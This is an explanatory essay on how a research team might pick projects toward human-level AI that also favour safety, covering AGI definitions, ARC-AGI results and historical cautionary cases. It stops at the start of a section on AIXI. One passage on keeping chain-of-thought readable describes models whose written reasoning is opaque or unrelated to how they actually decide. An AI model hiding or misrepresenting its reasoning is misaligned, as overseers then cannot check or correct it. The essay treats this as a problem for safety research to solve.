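# How to Choose Research Steps Toward Human-Level AI That Lead to Safer Outcomes

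## What is being chosen, and where AI research stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes how AGI went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

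Nobody can work on general intelligence directly. An experiment needs a particular task, some data and a way to tell whether the new version is better than the old one. So each team picks a narrow problem, such as how a program can remember what a user told it last week, and bets that working on it will help lead to general intelligence. This is true both in university laboratories and in large companies, where one group cleans training data and another designs rewards.

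The bet is reasonable. The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that to accumulated small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. That is some comfort to a small team, but the team still has to work out which small change to make.

To choose well, a researcher has to ask whether a project leads toward human-level AI and whether it moves the field toward a safer or a more dangerous kind of AI. These questions are easy to confuse. A slightly better chess program probably has no effect on either progress or safety. A method that makes AI systems much better at carrying out long plans may bring human-level AI closer while making it harder to control. A proof that a toy system never misbehaves may have no bearing on any system that anyone will build.

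The two questions differ in roughly the way that capability differs from alignment. Capability is what a system can do, whatever aims it serves, and alignment is how well its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it will tend to do, such as how willing it is to take risks or how it deals with people. But the second question covers more than the behaviour of one system. A project can also affect safety by making one design cheaper than its rivals, or by speeding up a protective technology relative to a dangerous one, which is the idea behind differential technological development.

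### Rival definitions and what they favour

The answer to the first question depends on what counts as reaching human-level AI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The term has since acquired many more definitions.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms. Its 2018 charter describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets beside those of other companies. By this standard, a research step is useful if it lets AI do more of the jobs that people pay for. Fletcher and Khan also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that no laboratory result could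 meet by itself.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychology instead. It defines an AGI as an AI with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience.

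A project that gave GPT-5 perfect memory storage and changed nothing else would raise its score from 57 to 67. The score would stay at 57 if the project instead only enabled it to prove famous open theorems, because the scale for mathematics stops at what a well-educated adult can do.

Another definition of AGI comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as a system that could learn any skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. Chollet objects that developers can get high scores on ordinary tests by using enough training data. On this view, a system should be judged by how little practice it needs to learn something new, so a large store of remembered facts counts only if it makes the next unfamiliar task quicker to learn.

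So better memory for AI agents closes the largest gap under one definition, counts under another only if employers' tasks require it, and counts under the third only if it speeds up learning. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) found a similar split in verdicts about whole systems. The paper tested the claim that existing AI already amounts to AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance and failed under those based on psychological testing and on learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer systems might score differently, but the split does not depend much on the scores, because the definitions measure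 different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to the same cause.

Burnell and colleagues offer a partial solution. They list ten mental faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If so, the weakest faculty is a sensible place to work under almost any definition of human-level AI. They concede that some parts of human thinking may not matter for machines.

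The broad definition at the start of this section is close to the one Genewein and colleagues use, which is the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The broad definition is vague about borderline cases, but this does little harm as long as researchers who call a project "progress toward AGI" can say which kind of progress they mean.

### The current approach

Most AI researchers now build on a single approach, and any narrow project adds to it, corrects it or is an attempt to replace it.

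The recipe begins with pretraining, which produces a large language model. Developers train a large neural network, of a type called a transformer, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human-written text. The training process slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each wrong prediction. After enough adjustments, the network has learned a great deal of grammar, many facts and common ways of arguing, because these all help it predict text.

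The next stage is fine-tuning, much of it by reinforcement learning. Developers give the model problems, score its attempts and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Scoring is easy where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and difficult or unreliable elsewhere. This stage was once a small part of training, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the training that follows pretraining has begun to match and even exceed it in computing power.

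The third ingredient is reasoning at run time. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can improve the answer by letting it write more steps or try several approaches. Steps written in ordinary language that people can inspect are called readable reasoning, or chain of thought.

Finally, developers surround the model with software that lets it search for documents, run code and use other programs. It can work through a task in a loop, checking the result of each action before it takes the next. Such a system is called an agent, and developers can run many agents together. An agent can keep notes and consult them, but the model's parameters normally stay frozen after release, so the network itself does not learn from the agent's work.

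Genewein and colleagues list some of the results this recipe had produced by December 2026. AI runs produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Another run generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. AI also translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws.

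All of these come from mathematics and software, where results are easy to check. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued more generally that current models could automate a domain if they knew enough about it and it gave an exact signal of correctness. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, gives models much less of both. The player gets a small game on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. People could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

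A low score of this kind can become outdated suddenly. AI systems scored poorly on the first ARC-AGI test from 2019 until 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models that reasoned at run time, began to make progress on it. A researcher who picks a project because AI cannot yet do something should keep checking whether that is still true.

### What researchers doubted in 2025

In a survey from early 2025, 76% of 475 researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, ran the survey for a report on the future of the field.

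The 76% may describe fewer than 475 people, and perhaps those with the strongest views on AGI, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and around a fifth were students.

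Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave two reasons for doubt. He said in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that gains since GPT-4 had been small and costly. He also argued that because current networks pass information in one direction only, they must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, so they learn those concepts piecemeal and leave gaps. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also held that larger language models alone would not reach human level. The heads of the leading companies disagreed. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying AGI could come as early as 2026, and remarks that such predictions help justify spending on computing hardware.

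Much of the doubters' case rested on the belief that progress was flattening out, and events have since weakened that part of it. Live Science mentioned OpenAI's failure to produce GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues were testing that model by October of the same year. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had, which is not true of 2026.

The proposition in the survey is harder to settle, because "current approaches" kept changing. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that in March 2026, models without run-time reasoning still did badly on the first ARC-AGI test, which dates from 2019. More pretraining alone had not solved it. A believer in scaling can fairly reply that run-time reasoning already existed when AAAI published its report, and that much of what followed continued the same approach. But Genewein and colleagues, whose report covers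 the mathematical results of 2026, still describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the present approach is insufficient for human-level AI. They say the missing parts include learning that continues after training, much longer working memory and reliable decision-making in changing surroundings. They expect some of these to come from extending the present approach rather than replacing it.

This disagreement affects which project to choose. If scaling alone will produce human-level AI, a small team's work on capability hardly matters, and the team might as well put all its effort into safety. If another component is needed, whoever supplies it could have a large influence and could do great harm.

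### Three candidate projects

Suppose ten researchers have two years of funding and want to advance general intelligence without making it more dangerous. They are considering three proposals.

One is a memory method that lets an agent keep learning after release. The agent would take lasting lessons from its own work. The difficulty is avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites what the agent already knows. The method is attractive because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and continual learning is one of the missing parts.

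Another is a training method that keeps a strong model's reasoning readable. A model can reach the right answer through written steps that people cannot follow, or that have little to do with how it got there, and training that scores only the answer does not discourage this. The team would look for a method that keeps the steps clear and honest as the model grows more capable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a related method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval), which aims to keep an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people.

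The last proposal is a neuroscience project to map the brain circuits behind social motives, such as the desire for approval from people we admire, or what most people feel when they see a stranger hurt. The team would try to learn how these circuits produce such motives, in the hope that designers could one day build something similar into an AI. Social motives are different from social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties describes as the ability to interpret social information and respond to it suitably. Someone can be good at this, as con artists are, without caring about other people.

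Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trend holds, the leading developers will have about a hundred times as much effective computing power at the end of the two-year grant as at the start. The team has the people and money for one of the three projects.

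## Testing whether a narrow project leads toward general intelligence

Before the ten researchers compare how safe their proposals are, they need to know whether any of the proposals would bring human-level AI closer. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have tended to overestimate this kind of progress. When a program does well on an easy version of a task, its makers count the result as a first step toward the hard version.

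### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel encountered this mistake in machine translation. Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the field began well. By 1952, a method based on little more than a Russian-English dictionary gave output that an expert in the subject could usually understand with some effort. Researchers then solved thousands of other problems, such as how to handle idioms, but they had solved the easy problems first. Many of the remaining ones involved ambiguities that human readers resolve by knowing about the world. In an example from Bar-Hillel (1960), anyone who reads "The box was in the pen" knows that the pen is a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen, and no dictionary of the time could supply that knowledge.

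Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to criticize AI research as a whole. The fallacy is to assume that all work on machine intelligence lies on a continuum ending in human-level AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey slightly closer to the moon, but it can't get there by climbing taller trees.

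*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) follows the first decade of computer chess, which is a good historical case. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. A year later another program played two passable amateur games on a full board, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Simon then wrote a chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. By 1965 the only improvement Dreyfus could find since Los Alamos was that programs used a full board, and they still played badly. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move a program looks ahead, so the method that had beaten a beginner soon became too slow.

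Dreyfus went too far in the other direction, arguing that programs that evaluated positions by rules of thumb would run into a fundamental limit. In 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Deep Blue could only play chess, though admirers had hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. A narrow project can stall before it reaches its own goal, as computer chess did in the 1960s, or reach that goal without bringing general intelligence much closer.

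### A narrow task that did generalise

Some narrow work has led much further. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has held up far better as a first step than the other two. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that it could also translate, answer questions and add small numbers when given a few examples in the prompt, without further training. The models that produced the mathematical results of 2026 came from the same line of work, though they also needed reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning.

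Next-word prediction probably generalised because text covers nearly everything people talk about. A network will better guess what follows "The box was in the pen" if it has represented the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Chess positions contain no such information about everyday things. A researcher considering a narrow task can therefore ask how many other things a system would have to learn to do it very well.

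Machine translation eventually worked too. Bar-Hillel had called its complete automation "wholly utopian" and dismissed using machines that learn as premature at best. He was right that the dictionary method had reached an impasse but wrong about what could replace it. An argument that commits the first-step fallacy can still have a true conclusion. Accusing a project's supporters of the fallacy is therefore no evidence that the project won't lead to general intelligence, though early success on an easy case is only weak evidence that it will.

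### Four tests for a narrow project

Better evidence has to come from the project itself, for example from testing whether the method transfers to tasks it was not built for. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure when its task or context changes slightly. If the team develops its memory method on software tasks, it could ask the same agent to do bookkeeping or plan a chemistry experiment, and see whether the agent still learns from its own work.

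A model that seems to transfer to a task new to the team may have already trained on that task. Mitchell describes a related problem called shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons. By 2021 machines had overtaken the measured human scores on several tests of reading and question answering, but many of those tests could be passed with shortcuts, and the machines still fell well short of people at reading in general. A failure to transfer can also mislead, since a sound method may need different settings for a different task. It helps if someone outside the team picks the new tasks after the team has finalized the method.

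The team can also check whether the method improves with more computing power and data. This matters a great deal if the leading developers will have a hundred times as much effective computing power by the end of the grant. Suppose the memory method cuts an agent's failures from 40% to 30% with a small model and from 20% to 18% with a model ten times larger, but makes no difference with one a hundred times larger. Larger models would avoid those failures without the method. If the method's benefit grows with model size, it probably adds something that scale alone does not.

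Neural networks would once have failed this test. According to Mitchell, in the 1980s and 1990s they worked on relatively simple problems but could not scale up to complex ones. They began to scale around 2010, thanks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. A careful team in 1990 could have run the test properly and abandoned what became the most productive idea in the field. Chess programs, by contrast, kept improving as computers got faster, but only at chess.

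A third check is whether the method still helps inside a complete system. In the late 1960s, Terry Winograd at MIT built SHRDLU, a program that followed English-like commands to move simulated blocks. Dreyfus (1992) recalled in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that it seemed researchers only had to extend such "micro-worlds", combine them and make them more realistic. But when they tried to write programs that understood children's stories, they failed because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. SHRDLU had not needed common sense because its world contained only blocks.

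Parts that work separately often fail to work together, but a team with a single component can test it fairly simply by measuring a good existing agent's performance with the component and then without it. The result depends on the rest of the agent. A memory method might greatly improve an agent that keeps no notes but add nothing to one that already keeps excellent notes, so a comparison with the bare model would overstate its value. A useful component may also look worthless because another part of the agent is too weak to use it.

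The remaining test is whether the project removes the component that holds the whole system back. The historian Thomas Hughes called such a component a "reverse salient" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. The term originally described a section of an advancing military front that has fallen behind the rest. In Thomas Edison's direct-current system, the low voltage made it expensive to send electricity beyond a certain distance. Edison tried a three-wire system, new generator arrangements, and storage batteries, but none fully solved the problem.

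Lasting memory is a reasonable candidate for the reverse salient of current AI, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. If a job needs every component to work, improving the weakest one helps most, and improving a strong one may not help at all. But Edison's case also shows how this test can go wrong. Alternating current, a rival system, solved the distance problem and made further repairs to direct current much less valuable. Similarly, a team may correctly identify what is holding today's AI back, but its solution may become obsolete because the field has found a way to avoid the problem.

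The tests suit the memory proposal best, because researchers can run an agent with and without the new component. A method for keeping reasoning readable would probably do poorly on all of them, but that is hardly an objection to a project whose main purpose is safety. Researchers cannot apply the tests to the neuroscience project until someone builds something from its findings. If they relied on these tests alone, they would neglect most work at that early stage.

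### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet has proposed a more general way to tell real generality from a narrow success. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and identifies intelligence with the efficiency. Much simplified, the contribution of each task to a system's intelligence is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

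averaged over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, including anything its designers built in, and experience is what it picks up through practice. Two programs might play a new game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They have the same skill, but the first acquired it far more efficiently.

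Developers can give a system skill by training it on large amounts of data or by supplying the intelligence themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists an April 2026 entry called the Human Intelligence Harness. A harness is the software around a model, and its designers built as much human intelligence into this one as they could. It scored 95.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. A month later, OpenClaw, an agent that its testers had adapted to play the games with memory and code tools, scored 5.2%. By Chollet's measure, much of the credit for the 95.3% belongs to the harness's designers.

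Nobody can calculate Chollet's fraction for a large language model, because nobody can quantify what the model absorbed from its training data. ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of the fraction, the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. A model would also need few actions if its developers had trained it on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some games private, which makes it harder to train on those games but does not prevent training on similar ones.

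### The ARC-AGI scores through 2026

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first test. Several models had reached 98.5% by the autumn of 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not list the set-up behind each score.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two members of the public had solved each task without special training. At the launch, eWeek reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3% and Claude 3.7 scored 0%. By November 2026, the best model in ARC Prize's table, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, had reached 95.8%.

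ARC Prize also runs a public contest under much tighter conditions. Contest entries get $50 of computing for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 under contest rules was 24.03% in November 2025. It rose to 91.25% in the December 2026 results, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning programs are open source and can run without an internet connection.

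The third test changed even faster. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best AI scored 0.26%. In July, The Decoder reported a jump from a record of 7.8% to 30.2%. Official scores came only from ARC Prize's own set-up until September, when the foundation began to publish two scores for a model, as its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the provider's set-up, software features from the model's developer also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the standard score for OpenAI's next model.

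| Date (2026) | System | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best AI at launch | ARC Prize's own | 0.26% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | Mowshowitz |
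| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's | 100% | ARC Prize |
| December | Tufa Labs | Contest entry | 72.56% | Faisal |

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores started an argument about whether the model or the software around it deserved the credit. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software. According to The Decoder, Chollet had already ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark during the summer, but he accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The 99.9% score is legitimate by that rule. OpenAI's software let the model keep its train of thought and did not contain solutions to the games, as a harness with human insights built in might. But the standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model then plays under the same conditions.

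In the standard set-up, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the provider's set-up, it stayed above 96% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Losing its reasoning between moves seems to have held Astra back, a small reverse salient that OpenAI removed with software around the model. The parameters stayed frozen, so Astra still did not learn lasting lessons from one job to the next, which is the goal of the team's memory proposal. But software like this may be an easier way to get some of the benefits the team expects from its method.

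ARC Prize also compared Astra's play with that of about 500 members of the public. In the provider's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It does not treat the result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its ability would prove. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

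Some other models in ARC Prize's table show why a high score on one test should not be treated as partial progress toward the next. For example, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first test and 81.7% on the second in November 2026, but only 2.55% on the third. Better software might raise that last score, but anyone who had judged the model's generality from the first two tests would have greatly overestimated how it would do on the third.

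### Whether ARC-AGI directed research

ARC Prize wanted to influence research as well as measure it. Its stated mission was to "serve as a North Star towards AGI" and direct effort towards systems capable of general intelligence (ARC Prize, 2025). There is decent evidence that it drew people in. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. ARC Prize reported that in 2024 it knew of at least eight attempts on the first test by organisations with more than $1 million in funding.

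The contest also rewarded ideas outside the mainstream. Its top paper award in 2025 went to a paper on recursive reasoning with tiny networks, and ARC Prize says the competition prompted several open-source methods for refining candidate answers. Without the prize, some of this work might never have happened, or the effort might have gone to other problems, though the organisers are not neutral judges of that.

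The evidence that ARC-AGI influenced research is much weaker for the leading companies. OpenAI tested o3 on the first ARC-AGI puzzles and featured the result when it announced the model, but it could have done so without building the model for the test. The foundation itself claimed in 2026 that earlier versions of the benchmark had "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, not that they had caused them. General-purpose models also improved at mathematics and programming over the same period, so their developers would have had good reasons to improve reasoning even without ARC-AGI. The benchmark seems to have directed a modest open community and given the large companies a well-known way to show progress they were mostly making anyway.

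### Lehman and Stanley's mazes

A deeper objection to all of these measures is that a researcher who always picks the step that seems closest to the goal will go wrong if the useful early steps look nothing like it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a version of this idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in mazes.

A small neural network steered each robot. The computer generated many networks, let each one steer for a fixed time, then chose some and made slightly altered copies of them. One version of the search favoured robots that finished close to the exit. The other did not consider distance to the exit and favoured novelty, which Lehman and Stanley measured as the average distance between a robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. The harder maze had dead ends that were close to the exit but walled off from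 it. A robot in one of them scored well for closeness but would have had to move away from the exit before it could reach it.

Lehman and Stanley ran each search 40 times on the harder maze. The search for closeness found a route to the exit in 3 runs and the search for novelty in 39. On an easier maze both searches always succeeded, but the search for closeness needed about three times as many attempts.

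The result depends on the maze being enclosed. A robot's final position is only a pair of coordinates, and an enclosed maze soon runs out of new places, so a search for new places is likely to find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened part of the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off outside, and the search for novelty rarely succeeded either. Measuring novelty by position also helped the search somewhat. Under a broader measure, a robot that spun around in a new way would have counted as novel without getting any closer to the exit.

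In a later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the lesson to science and invention. They argue that an ambitious goal is a poor guide to the next step, because the stepping stones to it rarely resemble it. For example, the inventors of vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers, but the first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes.

The history of AI gives Stanley and Lehman's argument some support. In 1960 a good chess program looked much more like a thinking machine than a program that guessed the next word did. Many people who developed machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s were working on specific tasks, and Mitchell recalls that they were often quick to distance themselves from AI. The later history supports the argument less. Once somebody had found a promising stepping stone, people with the distant goal in mind developed it furthest.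 OpenAI declared AGI as its goal in 2018 and then spent heavily on larger language models.

The maze experiment also compares two ways of scoring a step, rather than people with and without a goal. Lehman and Stanley knew where the exit was and counted a run as a success when a robot reached it. A researcher can likewise keep human-level AI as the goal while distrusting any score meant to measure the distance to it. Tests of transfer and scaling fit this advice fairly well because they measure what a method can be used for. A scale that adds up human faculties is less suitable because it measures resemblance to the finished product.

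Searching for novelty has drawbacks in research that it doesn't have in the mazes. A typical run tried tens of thousands of robots, and a failed robot mattered very little. A research field with thousands of teams can explore that widely, but ten people with two years of funding get one attempt, or perhaps two. A search for new AI capabilities could also come across a dangerous one early, whereas a robot that wanders into an unexplored corner does no harm. For a single team, the maze results are a reason to be wary of choosing the memory method just because memory is on a list of human faculties, but not a reason to stop asking where the work might lead.

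## Building part by part or starting from a general theory

Tests of transfer and scaling apply to one component at a time. A method could pass them all and still fail to lead to human-level AI if the field never manages to fit its components together. Some researchers therefore think AI research should begin with a theory of the whole mind, or of intelligence in general, and use it to choose which parts to build.

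### Newell's complaint

The best-known complaint about piecemeal research concerns psychology. Allen Newell was asked to comment on the other speakers' papers at a Carnegie Mellon symposium. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), he praised the papers but doubted that thirty more years of equally good ones would add up to a science of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to the ease with which people recall the last items on a list. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether the mind processes information serially or in parallel. Psychologists seemed to be playing twenty questions with nature, hoping that each experiment would settle one question and let them move on to the next. But the experiments never settled the questions. For example, people who hear different items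 in each ear find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this over 18 years, and *Science* had just published another explanation.

Newell thought this happened partly because people can do the same task in different ways. Experimenters often did not know which method their subjects had used, or they averaged over several methods, so anyone could reinterpret an old result by proposing that subjects had used a different method. Researchers also carried forward only a loose verbal summary of each experiment, so others could later dispute one result without accounting for the rest.

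Newell was more hopeful about AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation" because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. AI researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same task and see which does better. But Newell's first example of a genuine advance was SHRDLU, the blocks program whose methods later failed on children's stories.

### Clune's manual path

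Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, raised a similar worry about machine learning in *AI-GAs* (2019). He argues that most researchers are implicitly following a "manual" path to general AI, in which they first discover all the parts that intelligence might need and then somebody has to combine them. Nearly every paper contributes to the first phase by introducing or refining a single part, and hardly anyone talks about the second.

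Clune lists nearly sixty candidate parts and calls the list very partial. It includes efficient continual learning and solutions to catastrophic forgetting, so the ten researchers' memory proposal would cover one or two of the items.

Clune gives three reasons why combining the parts would be extraordinarily hard. First, there are many possible combinations. Even ten parts with three versions each allow 59,049 different machines. Second, the parts interact, so a version of one part may work well with some parts and badly with others. Sixty parts form 1,770 pairs, and a team that tested every pair would still miss problems that appear only when three or more parts interact. Third, the finished machine would be hard to debug. If it failed, engineers would have no easy way to tell which of its dozens or hundreds of interacting parts to adjust, and many of those parts would be black boxes.

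The habits of science make this worse. Universities and companies mostly reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas the second phase might take an effort like the Apollo programme. The successful attempts that Clune cites combined about six to thirteen parts, and the researchers could not work out how much each part had contributed.

Developers of language models have since avoided much of the combining problem. OpenAI never had to connect a translation program to an arithmetic program, because GPT-3 learned both skills in one network. This fits a trend Clune had described. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program whole systems by hand, then designed visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let a network learn everything. Clune proposes extending the trend to algorithms that generate general AI automatically, but still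 thinks the manual path is worth pursuing, because people understand a machine better if they have built it piece by piece.

Piecemeal work has also produced more cumulative progress than Newell's complaint would suggest. Genewein and colleagues credit small changes with most gains in efficiency, but researchers made those changes to systems that already worked, so they could see whether each one helped. The psychologists at Newell's symposium had no comparable system, because no model of the mind could perform all of their experimental tasks.

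### Soar, one program for many tasks

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out an experimental task, study all of one complex activity such as chess, or write a single program that performed all their tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), Newell spent much of his later career on the single program. He called it Soar, presented it as a unified theory of cognition and worked on it until his death in 1992.

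*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture as a software implementation of a general theory of intelligence. The theory is that one fixed set of memories and processes can support every kind of task, so only the agent's knowledge has to change between tasks. Soar keeps its current situation and goals in working memory. It has separate long-term memories for skills, facts and past experiences, and it stores skills as if-then rules.

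Soar works in a cycle. Rules that match the current situation propose possible actions, and other rules evaluate the proposals. Soar then selects an action, carries it out and starts again. If the task is to build a tower of blocks, one rule might propose moving each uncovered block onto the table, while another rejects any move that would dismantle the finished part of the tower. Sometimes the rules propose nothing or leave a tie, or Soar doesn't know how to carry out the action it has selected. Soar then works on the difficulty as a separate problem, using the same cycle. Chunking turns the solution into a new rule, so that Soar can act at once when the problem comes up again.

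Laird uses a small puzzle to show how Soar's parts work together. The agent is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw that person's sister. It uses its rules to interpret the instructions, rotates the word in a visual memory and recognises "MOM". It then looks up its mother's sister among its facts and searches its past experiences for their last meeting. Soar has to combine abilities that psychologists might study in separate experiments.

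Soar, a research programme that began in the early 1980s, has a respectable record. Researchers have used it to run robots, computer game characters and large distributed simulations. Soar and two similar architectures, ACT-R and Sigma, also led to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what such systems share.

Critics doubted that Newell's approach had solved his original problem. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that it did not overcome the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s and that it added a problem of irrelevant detail. A program will not run until programmers have settled thousands of small matters that the theory does not cover. If the program then behaves like a person, it is hard to know whether the theory explains why.

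Most AI researchers ended up adding their parts to large neural networks rather than to Soar. These networks learn from data much of what a Soar programmer would have written as rules. But some of Soar's organisation has proved useful again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses systems like Soar as a model for organising agents built on language models, and Soar's own publication list for 2025 includes a system in which a language model writes Soar rules. Soar's separation of memories is also useful to the team with the memory proposal. Today's agents can already keep notes, which resemble Soar's memories of facts and experiences. The lasting lessons the team wants would be closer to Soar's memory for skills, which changes what the agent does without the agent having to look anything up.

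### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Soar is modelled on the human mind. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theory of the best possible behaviour for an agent of any design. It is the most complete general theory of intelligence so far.

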